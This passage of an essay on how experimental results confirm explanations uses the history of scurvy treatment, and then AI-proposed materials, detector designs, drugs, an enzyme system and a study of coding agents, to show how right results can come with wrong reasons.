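| Possibility | Before the trial | After the patient recovers | After a substitute then fails |
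|---|---|---|---|
| The remedy works for reason A | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| The remedy works for reason B | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| The remedy does not work | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The recovery raises the probability that the remedy works from 0.6 to 0.93, but A and B are still equally likely. A thousand recoveries wouldn't change that, because both predict recovery equally well.

To tell A and B apart, someone has to test them under conditions where they predict different results. In the last column, a doctor gives another patient a substitute that should succeed with a probability of 0.9 if A is right, but only 0.1 otherwise. When the substitute fails, A becomes very unlikely. The probability that the original remedy works falls only from 0.93 to 0.88, because nobody has retested it. The history of scurvy shows how easily people can get this last inference wrong.

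### Lind's trial

Scurvy is a disease that makes the gums swell, loosens the teeth and eventually kills. It results from a lack of vitamin C, and was once the leading cause of death among sailors on long voyages. On 20 May 1747, the naval surgeon James Lind chose twelve patients on HMS *Salisbury* whose cases were as similar as possible. He kept them in the same part of the ship, gave them the same basic diet, and treated them in pairs. Chick, in *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin*, quotes his account of the treatments:

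| Daily treatment for each man in the pair | Acidic? |
|---|---|
| A quart of cider | Yes |
| Elixir of vitriol, a medicine containing sulphuric acid | Yes |
| Vinegar | Yes |
| Half a pint of sea water | No |
| Two oranges and a lemon | Yes |
| A paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients, with barley water soured with tamarinds | Yes |

The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the men who had eaten it was fit for duty, and the other was soon well enough to nurse the rest.

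Lind's trial met most of the conditions for an outcome check. A ship's captain needed no theory of scurvy to see whether a man was fit for duty, and the other pairs served as controls. Only two men received each treatment, but the difference was large. Ulrich Tröhler notes in a 2003 commentary for the James Lind Library that Lind gave no reason for choosing these six treatments.

The trial also showed that acidity was unlikely to explain why the fruit worked, because eight of the other ten men had taken something acidic without the same benefit. According to BlueSci's *Forgotten knowledge*, Lind saw that acids alone were not enough, but many people continued to think that any acid could replace citrus fruit.

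Fresh fruit was difficult to store on a ship, so Lind then recommended a concentrate, made by heating the juice close to boiling for several hours. Heat destroys much of the vitamin C, and later observers could find no benefit from the concentrate.

Captain James Cook kept his crew almost free of scurvy on a three-year voyage and gave much of the credit to malt wort, a drink made from sprouted grain. But he had also collected fresh vegetables whenever he reached land, and he had no control to show which had helped. Chick thought the wort could have had some effect, because sprouting grain produces vitamin C. According to the James Lind Library commentary, Cook's leadership and the fresh vegetables kept the crew healthy, and his praise of the wort delayed the introduction of lemon juice.

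In 1794, HMS *Suffolk* sailed to Madras with a daily ration of lemon juice. The voyage took 23 weeks and nobody developed scurvy. The navy approved a regular ration the following year. Its hospital at Haslar had admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780, but only two from 1806 to 1810. By then the navy had a recipe, made with Mediterranean lemons, that prevented scurvy on long voyages, though nobody knew why it worked.

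### From lemons to limes

According to Idle Words (2010), the navy switched from lemons to West Indian limes in 1860. It mainly wanted to buy from British plantations, but the theory that acid prevented scurvy made the change look safe, because the limes were more acidic. People also used "lime juice" to mean the juice of either fruit.

Harriette Chick and her colleagues eventually compared lime and lemon juice in *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918). Fresh lime juice was about a quarter as effective as fresh lemon juice, and preserved lime juice was useless. One monkey developed severe scurvy on a small daily ration of fresh lime juice and recovered when it received the same amount of lemon juice. The navy's juice had also stood in open tanks and passed through copper pipes, and both air and copper help destroy vitamin C.

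Few people noticed the problem at first because steamships had made most voyages shorter. A person may live on a deficient diet for four to eight months before showing clear symptoms. On a three-month voyage, a well-fed crew would probably have stayed healthy on lemon juice, lime juice or plain water. The likelihood ratio, in the terms used for the mercury thermometer, was therefore about 1, and a healthy crew was no evidence for any of the three.

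Polar expeditions kept men away from fresh food for much longer. In 1850 HMS *Investigator* went to the Arctic with lemon juice, and its crew had remarkably little scurvy in the first two years. In 1875 George Nares took the *Alert* and the *Discovery* to the Arctic with lime juice, and his men were suffering severely from scurvy by the end of the first winter. An Admiralty inquiry into his expedition reached no satisfactory conclusion. The expeditions may have differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on animals.

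People use an explanation to decide which parts of a recipe they can safely change. If acid prevented scurvy, the navy could replace lemons with limes or store the juice for months. If the juice worked because of a fragile substance, either change might make it ineffective. Both explanations predicted healthy crews as long as the navy used good lemon juice. Their predictions differed once it switched to limes, but this became visible only on voyages long enough for the men to fall ill.

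### A second wrong explanation

When lime juice failed to prevent scurvy, some doctors began to doubt that citrus juice worked. The failure was strong evidence against the acid theory but hardly any evidence against lemons.

Their doubts grew after Frederick Jackson's expedition to Franz Josef Land, which began in 1894. The men on shore ate fresh polar bear meat every day and stayed healthy. Those on the ship disliked it and lived on salted and preserved meat. The expedition's doctor, Reginald Koettlitz, watched each of them swallow his lime juice, yet the whole crew developed scurvy and two men died. Koettlitz decided that scurvy was slow poisoning by ptomaines, which he believed bacteria produced in badly preserved meat. He called the benefit of traditional remedies "a delusion".

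The ptomaine theory explained why fresh meat prevented scurvy, but the vitamin theory explains it too, because fresh meat contains enough vitamin C. Jackson and Vaughan Harley also tested the ptomaine theory on monkeys. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900) reports that animals fed meat from newly opened tins did not get scurvy, while those fed meat from tins opened several days earlier developed what looked like scurvy. A third group ate the old meat with an apple or a banana each day and became less ill. The editorial presented the results as strong support for the ptomaine theory, although one would expect the third group's milder illness if fruit supplied something the animals lacked.

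Koettlitz was also the senior doctor on Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition, from 1901 to 1904. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* (Armston-Sheret, 2024) describes how the organisers ruled out salt meat and worried about the purity of tinned food. The medical staff examined every tin before the cook served it, but scurvy still broke out. Scott switched the men to fresh seal meat and they recovered. The ptomaine and vitamin theories both predicted this recovery, so it could not show which was right.

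In November 1902, Scott set out across the ice with Edward Wilson and Ernest Shackleton. To save weight, he had seal meat boiled repeatedly to remove the water. According to the ptomaine theory, the meat should have been reasonably safe because it was fresh when prepared. But boiling had destroyed the vitamin C, and all three men developed scurvy. This result favoured the vitamin theory, which nobody had yet worked out.

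On Scott's next expedition, three men travelled for five weeks in the Antarctic winter of 1911 and returned without scurvy. Scott used their ration, which contained no vitamin C, for his journey to the South Pole. Five weeks was long enough to test whether the food was satisfying, but too short to test whether men could live on it for several months. Edward Evans, who led the last group that Scott sent back, developed scurvy so severe that he needed a rescue party to finish the journey.

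By then there was a better test of the ptomaine theory. In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frölich reported that guinea pigs fed only on grain developed a disease very like scurvy, and that fresh cabbage or fruit juice could prevent it. The animals had eaten no meat, so tainted meat could not have been the cause. Guly (2011) says in *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration* that most people accepted the vitamin explanation by about 1920, but a few held out until chemists isolated vitamin C in 1932.

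### When people try many remedies

Lemon juice was only one of many suggested cures for scurvy. According to the James Lind Library commentary, the navy's medical board was not unreasonable to ignore Lind at first, because it was inundated with suggestions. If people test enough remedies, some useless ones will appear to work.

Suppose that a man on a useless remedy has a 10 per cent chance of recovering well within six days. The probability that both men in a pair will do so is 0.1², or 1 per cent. If a surgeon tests six useless remedies on six pairs, the probability that at least one remedy will seem to succeed is

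1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06.

If a person tests a hundred useless remedies, each with a 1% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. If one more remedy works and passes the test, on average about one useless remedy will also pass. Someone who hears about only one success cannot tell whether that remedy works or passed by luck.

The surgeon can check the successful remedies by testing them again on new patients, since a useless remedy has only a 1 per cent chance of passing a second time. Lind later published letters from four naval surgeons about 232 patients who had recovered after taking fruit juice. The letters were useful, but a surgeon whose patients had not recovered might have been less likely to write.

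Showing only successes is much less of a problem when success hardly ever happens by chance. One physicist told Collins that the largest TEA lasers might work only one day in five. Demonstrating them only on good days would have exaggerated their reliability, but a visitor who saw one make a wall smoke would still have been right to believe that the laser could work.

### When the word "success" depends on the theory

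Calling a device a laser implies something about how its atoms produce light, and calling a patient's illness scurvy is a diagnosis. But people can usually avoid the disputed terms, as Norton recommends, by asking whether a board is charred or a man's gums have healed.

Theory-ladenness causes more trouble when people need the disputed theory to decide whether they have succeeded. The bacteriologist Almroth Wright thought scurvy came from too much acid in the blood, and Scott's last expedition carried a sodium salt to make the blood more alkaline. A doctor who gave a patient this salt and then tested the patient's blood might have reported success while the patient's gums were still bleeding. If Wright was wrong about the cause, the blood test would not show that the treatment had worked.

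People can also use an obvious outcome to protect a theory from failure. After scurvy broke out on his first expedition, Scott suspected that the tinned meat had contained ptomaine in amounts too small to taste or smell. He had no independent check for such small amounts, so his only evidence that the meat was tainted was that the men who ate it had fallen ill. If illness counts as proof that the meat was tainted, no outbreak of scurvy can be evidence against the theory that tainted meat causes it.

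A diagnosis can be doubtful for more ordinary reasons too. Guly points out that people who lacked vitamin C often lacked other vitamins, and that doctors may have called other diseases scurvy. If a doctor gave lemon juice to patients with several diseases, it might fail to cure many of them even if it always cured scurvy. The doctor could reduce this problem by agreeing on a list of symptoms beforehand and recording each one separately.

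A plainer description of the outcome can make it less relevant to the claim being tested. Weber and his critics might have agreed on how often two bars jumped at the same moment, but they would still have disagreed about why. The laser's builders wanted a powerful beam and the navy wanted healthy sailors, so both could succeed without an agreed explanation. But Weber wanted to show that gravitational waves existed, so he had to persuade other physicists that his explanation of the coincidences was right.

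## Testing discoveries proposed by AI systems in the laboratory

AI systems have proposed new materials, scientific instruments and drug treatments, and people have tested whether they work. If a proposal depended on a sufficiently unfamiliar idea, people might disagree about what would count as a successful test, and argue as physicists did over Weber's bars. Whether this has happened depends on who chose the question in each case, who designed the test, who read the result, and whether any of them needed a concept they did not have.

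*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes an early case, Adam, a robot that King helped to build in the 2000s to study yeast genes. All the concepts Adam used were familiar. It stored existing biological knowledge and competing hypotheses as statements in formal logic. It chose experiments that would distinguish the hypotheses, carried them out, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Newer systems learn from far more text and data, so it is harder to tell which ideas their proposals draw on.

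### A-Lab and its X-ray patterns

In November 2023, a group in Berkeley, California, announced results from A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that mixes powders, heats them, and uses X-rays to identify the product. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the group claimed to have made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days, or 43 with some human help. They argue that none of the materials was new.

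*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) took its targets from the Materials Project, a database that includes many crystals known only from calculations. The researchers looked for compounds that should be stable but did not appear in the main database of known crystals. They removed any that were toxic, radioactive or hard to handle, and kept those with readily available ingredients. Software trained on published recipes then suggested ingredients and a temperature for each target. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program proposed a new recipe. The laboratory tried 353 recipes, and 30 per cent produced their targets.

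To identify a product, A-Lab used powder X-ray diffraction. X-rays scattered by a powdered crystal are strong only at certain angles. In the simplest case, a peak appears at an angle 2*θ* to the incoming beam, where

*λ* = 2*d* sin *θ*,

*λ* is the wavelength and *d* is the distance between neighbouring layers of atoms. The positions of the peaks therefore depend on the layer spacing, and their heights depend on which atoms are where.

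For each target, the group trained a neural network on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds containing the same elements. To read a new pattern, the software ran 100 versions of the network, each with half of its connections switched off, and took the most common answer. A second program then adjusted a model of the crystal to make the pattern calculated from the model fit the measured one.

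A-Lab had no measured pattern for any target, so the software simulated one from the predicted structure. The prediction being tested therefore determined which reading would confirm it. The same is true of LIGO's templates, and it isn't necessarily a problem, because a sample can still produce a different pattern. But agreement among 100 networks adds little assurance when they have all learned from the same list of compounds. If the substance in the sample is not on the list, they may all give the same wrong answer.

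Leeman and colleagues' main objection is that, by their count, 24 of the 36 samples the group classed as full successes were probably known disordered compounds. The magnesium and nickel in a crystal, for example, can alternate in a regular arrangement (ordered) or share the same set of positions at random (disordered). The calculations behind the Materials Project cannot put three-quarters of a magnesium atom and a quarter of a nickel atom in one position, so the database lists every compound as ordered. Heated powders often form the disordered version instead, and chemists had already made many of these.

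| Predicted compound | How X-rays could reveal order | What the A-Lab data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Mg₃NiO₄ | An extra peak near 21.1 degrees | No such peak |
| Mg₃MnNi₃O₈ | A peak near 18.4 degrees with 59 per cent of the strongest peak's intensity, instead of 33 per cent | A much weaker peak than the ordered model predicted |
| Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ | Some very weak extra peaks | Nothing to separate the ordered and disordered versions |

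In the first case, the size of the crystal's repeating unit also fits a random mixture. It measures 4.2140 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in magnesium oxide, 4.1718 in nickel oxide, and 4.2031 in the structure that the A-Lab group fitted to its sample. If the size changes in proportion to the amount of nickel, nickel must make up

(4.2140 − 4.2031) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26

of the metal atoms. The recipe called for 0.25.

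In the third case, X-rays could not show whether the tin and antimony atoms were ordered or disordered. X-rays scatter from electrons, and in this compound tin has lost four of its 50 electrons and antimony five of its 51, so both have 46. Swapping them hardly changes the pattern, so the likelihood ratio between the ordered and disordered versions is about 1. The disordered version was the better guess because chemists had already made it in the 1980s.

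Leeman and colleagues also found very poor fits between model and data in 18 of the 36 cases, and three compounds that others had already reported. In eight cases, the original group had fitted a different structure from the one predicted, usually a disordered version. Changing the structure is reasonable if the claim is only that a compound of a certain composition forms, but if the claim is that the predicted ordered crystal exists, the change removes the result that could have counted against it. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they do not claim that their own fits are definitive.

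In *Author Correction*, published in January 2026, the A-Lab group (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) dropped one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake and reanalysed the remaining 40 successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and found the other four inconclusive. Leeman and colleagues had discussed a different set of 36, which included two samples that people had reground and reheated but excluded seven in which the target made up less than half of the product. The A-Lab group also said that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

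The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, and it notes earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. It supports the claim that A-Lab can often make a compound it has no recipe for, which is useful but much weaker than the claim that it discovered 41 new materials in 17 days. Many of the automated fits could have been poor even though 36 successes were confirmed, because the software may have identified the main substance in a mixture correctly while missing others.

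The chemists who judged A-Lab had known about disorder for decades, so they already had the concepts they needed to check the software's reading. *Dara* (2025) presents a later program that considers several explanations of the same X-ray pattern. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), A-Lab's users ran this program and then had human experts evaluate its results. The problem is not confined to A-Lab. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) describes another project that made seven of 16 targets from a database, six of which had reportedly been made before.

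### Detectors that exist in a simulator

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that each study in materials science state whether it reports a design, a synthesized material, a measured property or a confirmed claim. The same distinction is useful for instruments. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari report designs in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in a journal in April 2025). They used a search program called Urania to look for arrangements of lasers and mirrors that would detect gravitational waves better than LIGO Voyager, a proposed successor to the present detectors.

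They started with a grid of optical parts whose settings could turn it into many different detectors. For example, a mirror set to let nearly all the light through is almost the same as no mirror, so Urania could explore new layouts by making small changes to a few hundred numbers. For each set of numbers, a standard simulator called Finesse calculated the weakest wave the detector could sense at each of 100 frequencies. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, the search produced more than 50 designs that beat Voyager in the simulator.

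The physicists chose which frequencies mattered, how to calculate the score, and what limits to place on the mirrors and laser power. They also adjusted Voyager's settings for each range of frequencies, so a new design had to beat the best version they could find of the existing layout. For waves produced just after two neutron stars merge, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. It could detect the same event 4.1 times as far away, and therefore in a volume about 69 times as large (4.1³).

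If the simulator is accurate, such a score shows that accepted physics allows a detector of this sensitivity, given the sources of noise in the calculation. It cannot show that the accepted physics is right or that other sources of noise are small. Krenn and colleagues ran into two problems of this kind. In one, they scored designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, and Urania produced detectors with very narrow resonances at exactly those frequencies, which made them look much better than they were. King argues that science suits AI partly because nature does not try to deceive anyone. The same is true of a simulator, but a search for high scores will tend to find its mistakes, since a mistake can produce a high score.

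The second problem was thermal vibration of the mirror coatings, which the main comparison left out, although it included quantum noise and laser noise. Krenn and colleagues later calculated the thermal noise for a few simplified designs and found it unacceptably high in those with a very short space between two lightweight mirrors. They repeated the optimisation with a minimum length of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres, which lets the light spread over a larger area of each mirror.

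A simple calculation shows how much an omission like this can matter. Independent noises combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the old detector has quantum noise of 1 and the new one has 0.25. If there is no other noise, the new detector is four times as sensitive. But if both also have thermal noise of 0.5, their total noises are

√(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12 and √(0.25² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.56,

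and the new detector is only twice as sensitive. The gain in the volume of space falls from 64 times to 8.

The physicists could score a design without understanding it, but understanding it helped them decide what else to check. They worked out how several of the best designs operate, using familiar ideas such as an optical spring, in which the pressure of light acts on a mirror like a spring. In one case, they gave up half of the sensitivity for a simpler layout. They published the whole collection so that other physicists could look for ideas in the rest.

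Caltech Experimental Gravity's project page, *Generative Optical Design*, describes designs that "dramatically outperform anything humans have conceived". This claim is too strong, because the designs have beaten others only in a simulator. *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* says more cautiously that a few could become upgrades to existing observatories after successful testing. Later work has mostly made the search faster. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) uses a neural network in place of the slow simulator, which adds another step to check. *ADAPT for Science* (2026) uses a faster simulator but still treats the amounts of laser noise as fixed conventions.

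If physicists build one of these detectors, they will be in a better position than Weber's critics. They can push its mirrors with a known force, as LIGO's scientists do, and then run it alongside LIGO to see whether both record the same waves.

### Drugs tested with standard assays

Google's AI co-scientist and Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, propose hypotheses in biology and medicine. According to King, co-scientist uses multiple software agents to generate, debate, rank and refine them. In one trial, Google's researchers asked it for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists chose among its suggestions, and laboratories tested whether the chosen drugs reduced the survival of leukaemia cells. FutureHouse's researchers asked Robin about dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed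 helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and suggested drugs including ripasudil, a glaucoma treatment. People carried out the experiments, and Robin analysed the data.

Both tests used standard assays, which are established procedures for measuring a particular effect, such as how many cells survive a dose. The biologists who developed these assays did so for other purposes, so the assays do not depend on the AI system's hypothesis. A laboratory can also calibrate an assay with a substance known to have the effect and another known not to have it. One common measure of how well the assay separates the two is

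Z′ = 1 − 3(*s*₁ + *s*₂) / |*m*₁ − *m*₂|,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average readings for the two substances, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations. Suppose 100 per cent of cells survive in plain solvent and 10 per cent survive a known poison, with standard deviations of 4 and 2. Z′ is then 0.8, and laboratories usually consider anything above 0.5 good. If a proposed drug then has no effect, its defenders cannot easily blame the assay.

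Franklin considered this type of calibration normal in science, and Weber's critics found it very hard to provide. But it does not guarantee that the assay measures the right thing. Laboratories often test how well cells clear debris by giving them tiny fluorescent beads and measuring how brightly the cells glow. A drug that made the beads stick to the outside of the cells could produce the same glow. To check for this, a laboratory can cool some of the cells, which largely stops them from swallowing beads but still lets beads stick to them. When the system that proposed a drug also analyses the data, people should hide from it which samples received the drug.

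Even an excellent assay is a long way from showing that patients benefit. Many substances kill leukaemia cells in a dish, including some that kill healthy cells just as easily. A useful drug has to reach the diseased cells at a dose that patients can tolerate, and then help them live longer or feel better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an effect in cells has a 0.95 probability of being real. If so, there is a 0.3 probability that the drug will have the same effect safely in the body, and if it does, a 0.2 probability that this will help patients. The probability of all three is

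0.95 × 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.06.

Repeating the assay could raise only the first number. Choosing a drug that doctors already prescribe may raise the second, because doctors know more about its safe doses. Only a trial in patients, like the one Lind ran with his sailors, can measure the benefit directly.

Google's researchers also asked co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A group at Imperial College London already knew the answer from its own unpublished experiments, and co-scientist proposed the same explanation. This was closer to calibrating the AI system than to testing a new claim about bacteria. The value of the calibration depends on how much of the answer the system could have picked up from the group's earlier papers on related work.

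### Measuring success as a cost per gram

In some projects, the quantity that matters is one almost anyone can understand, such as cost. In 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that OpenAI's GPT-5, connected to Ginkgo's automated laboratory, had reduced the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which means making proteins with machinery taken out of cells instead of growing living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and the results guided its next proposals.

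The measure of success is

cost per gram = cost of a litre of the mixture / grams of protein it produces.

If a mixture costs £100 per litre and each litre produces half a gram of protein, the protein costs £200 per gram. If another mixture costs £80 per litre and each litre produces 0.8 grams, the protein costs £100 per gram. A researcher can see that the second mixture is cheaper per gram without knowing why it works better.

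People still have to agree on what to include in the cost, because a calculation that covers only ingredients may favour a mixture that needs more labour or equipment. They also need a reliable measurement of the protein. If the protein is fluorescent, the laboratory can measure its glow, but an ingredient that affects the glow could distort the measurement. Weighing some purified protein would provide an independent check. The result also applies only to the conditions tested, and a mixture that works for one protein in a tiny well may not work for another protein in a large vessel.

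When a laboratory tests many mixtures, the best result may be due to luck. Suppose 1,000 mixtures are equally good, and each measurement of yield has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. The best result will typically be about 32 per cent above the average. If the ingredients cost the same, the cost per gram will seem to have fallen by about 24 per cent, though nothing has improved. The laboratory can correct for this by making the winning mixture several more times alongside the old one, and comparing the two using only the new measurements.

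### The enzyme system that Anthropic announced

On 23 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists had asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 software agents searched for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes, and selected 20 for a closer look.

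One agent reported a series of short, repeated pieces of DNA next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes, has a similar arrangement. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Anthropic's scientists wrote the initial instructions and carried out the laboratory experiments, while the agents decided which leads to follow.

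A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had not yet published their findings, but had shared important findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic might have used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published description of the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

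The announcement and the argument that followed involve several claims, which require different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would help to settle it | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The repeats sit beside the enzyme's gene | The DNA sequences themselves | Anthropic and Mestre both report it |
| People could program the system to act on a chosen target | Experiments that change the repeats and see whether the target changes | Anthropic's first experiments suggest that it may be possible |
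| The system can edit genes | DNA sequences from before and after treatment | Not demonstrated |
| Claude found the pattern without help from Mestre's work | Records of the training data and the prompts | Disputed |

Even if Mestre is right about everything, the enzyme will work just as well. The dispute matters for credit and for judging what Claude can do, since a system that has seen the answer has not shown that it can find the answer on its own. The dispute hardly affects the evidence for the pattern itself, because other biologists can look at the same DNA.

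Biologists already know how to test for gene editing. They could direct ART at a chosen piece of DNA in one group of cells, leave out the targeting instructions in a second group, and disable the enzyme in a third. They would then sequence the DNA from all three. Finding the intended change only in the first group would be strong evidence of editing, whatever people thought about Claude's reasons for selecting the enzyme.

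A negative result would be harder to interpret. ART might not edit genes at all, or it might need another protein that the biologists had not supplied. It might also do something else, which a test for editing would miss. Until they knew which explanation was correct, biologists would face a mild form of the experimenter's regress. They could reduce the uncertainty by running a known editing system in the same cells, but this would not show that the conditions suited ART.

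### Whether AI science has met the regress

In all six cases, people set the goal and either chose the read-out or could check it with methods they already trusted:

| Case | Who chose the question | Who designed or ran the test | Who read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | Researchers, from a database of predictions | Software planned the recipes and robots carried them out | Software, with a later check by people |
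| Gravitational-wave detectors | Physicists | Physicists set up the simulation | The simulator, with physicists analysing some designs |
| Co-scientist's leukaemia drugs | Researchers | Scientists used standard assays | Scientists |
| Robin's eye-disease drugs | Researchers named the disease and Robin proposed a mechanism | Robin proposed experiments and people ran them | Robin's software, with people able to check |
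| Protein synthesis | OpenAI and Ginkgo | GPT-5 proposed mixtures and robots tested them | Automated measurements |
| ART | Anthropic's biologists began the search and Claude's agents chose the lead | Anthropic's scientists ran the experiments | Anthropic's scientists |

The judges already had the concepts they needed. Some of the detectors were puzzling at first, but physicists already had a measure of sensitivity and a simulator to calculate it. A-Lab came closest to inferential circularity, because its software compared each sample with a pattern derived from the prediction under test. Critics exposed the problem because they knew what disordered crystals look like. The mistake in the read-out was serious but ordinary, and better analysis could correct most of it. ART could produce an experimenter's regress if its experiments fail, but biologists have many things to try before they reach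 that point.

This record is encouraging, but AI systems have mostly worked on problems that people already knew how to score. Krenn and colleagues say their approach needs a very large number of possibilities, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective. A field that meets these conditions already has an agreed description of success. Weber's field had no such description, and neither did the study of heat before thermometers.

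King notes that some of the earliest discovery programs tried to generate their own concepts, and he regards inventing concepts that the designers never specified as an unsolved problem. An AI system that learned to do this well might propose a new physical quantity along with an instrument to measure it. People judging the proposal could not rely on an existing assay or simulator, and might have to build trust in the instrument gradually, as Regnault and his predecessors did with thermometers.

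## Checking the explanation when an AI system gets the right result

The people who tested A-Lab's materials and co-scientist's drugs mainly wanted to know whether the AI systems' predictions were right. An AI system usually also gives a reason for its result, and a wrong reason can mislead people later, as the acid theory of scurvy misled the navy. In 2026 several researchers tested whether AI systems' explanations were as good as their results.

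### Telling muons from electrons

In *Position*, Eulig (2026) gave coding agents (AI systems that write and run their own programs) a particle physics problem to which he already knew a good answer. A light sensor sits in ice while a particle passes 10 to 25 metres away. The particle is either an electron or a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, and both give off light as they travel. The agent had to find out whether the times when photons reach the sensor can be used to tell which particle passed. It could run Geant4, a standard simulator, to produce 50 events of either kind at a chosen distance.

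A muon travels in a long straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so only a short stretch of its track shines directly at the sensor. This light arrives first, within a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and scattered light and light from secondary particles follow. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. A good measure is therefore

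early fraction = photons within 1 nanosecond of the first photon / all photons in the event.

At 10 and 20 metres, the early fraction is about twice as large for muons as for electrons.

Eulig ran 28 episodes, 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and four each with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He used four kinds of prompt, and counted how often an agent reached a correct result with a wrong explanation:

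| Prompt | What the agent received | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The question alone | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| B | The question and five compulsory steps, one of which was to challenge its own conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| C | The early fraction and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| D | Two hints, one partly correct and one false | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| All | | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

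He classed an episode as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if the agent's final report met three conditions:

1. The agent proposed a measure and gave a physical reason for it.
2. The measure produced the claimed result when Eulig reran it on the agent's own data, at the distances the agent had presented as evidence.
3. The reason contradicted the agent's own data, or the agent stated it as a general rule after testing it at only one or two distances.

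One Gemini run gave an unsupported reason but did not meet the second condition. The agent claimed almost complete separation at 10 metres, but its measure scored 0.56 there, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

An agent that offers no reason cannot meet the first condition, which makes prompt B look better than it was. Four of the five Claude agents that followed the compulsory steps gave up on timing and used the number of photons or a statistical classifier without explaining why it worked. The steps may have prevented wrong explanations partly by discouraging agents from giving any.

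None of the five Claude agents with prompt A found the early fraction, while all five with prompt C used it correctly and warned that it became unreliable at 25 metres. With prompt D, all five rejected the false hint that electrons have the larger early fraction. One of them then chose a different measure, the standard deviation of the arrival times. Although this agent had used its data to reject the hint, it did not use them to correct its own claim that the geometry of the muon's track spreads the light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Its table gave 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres and 6.52 for electrons.

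These numbers are too small to estimate how common the problem is. Even if all the prompts had been the same, 4 cases in 20 would be compatible with a true rate from about 6 to 44 per cent. Eulig classified every report himself, and he claims only that such failures exist.

### A measure that fails at 25 metres

Three of the Claude agents with prompt A made the same mistake independently. Instead of counting the photons in the first nanosecond, they counted those in the first 20 to 25 per cent of each event's own duration. Eulig compared the two measures:

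| Measure | Distance | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20–25 per cent of the event | 10 m | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| First 20–25 per cent of the event | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| First nanosecond | 10 m | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| First nanosecond (larger sample) | 25 m | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The agents' measure works well at 10 metres. Their explanation was that the electron's compact shower concentrates its light at the start of the event, but the third row shows that the muon has the sharper start.

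Their measure worked because electrons produce more light. At close range, a typical electron event contains 114 photons and a typical muon event contains 14. With more photons, one is more likely to arrive very late. This stretches the event, so its first quarter lasts longer and includes more of the other photons.

Because of this effect, the measure would separate the particles even if their light had exactly the same timing. If the rate of arrivals fell exponentially in the same way for both, an average of about 72 per cent of the photons would fall in the first quarter of an event with 114 photons, but only about 55 per cent in an event with 14. At 25 metres both kinds of event contain about four photons, so the advantage disappears.

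Neither measure is much use at 25 metres, so the contrast between them is smaller than it may sound. Eulig argues that the early fraction fails there only because there are too few photons. In a larger sample, the agents' measure reverses, giving 0.48 for electrons and 0.53 for muons, which their explanation cannot account for.

### Two checks, and whether the circle returns

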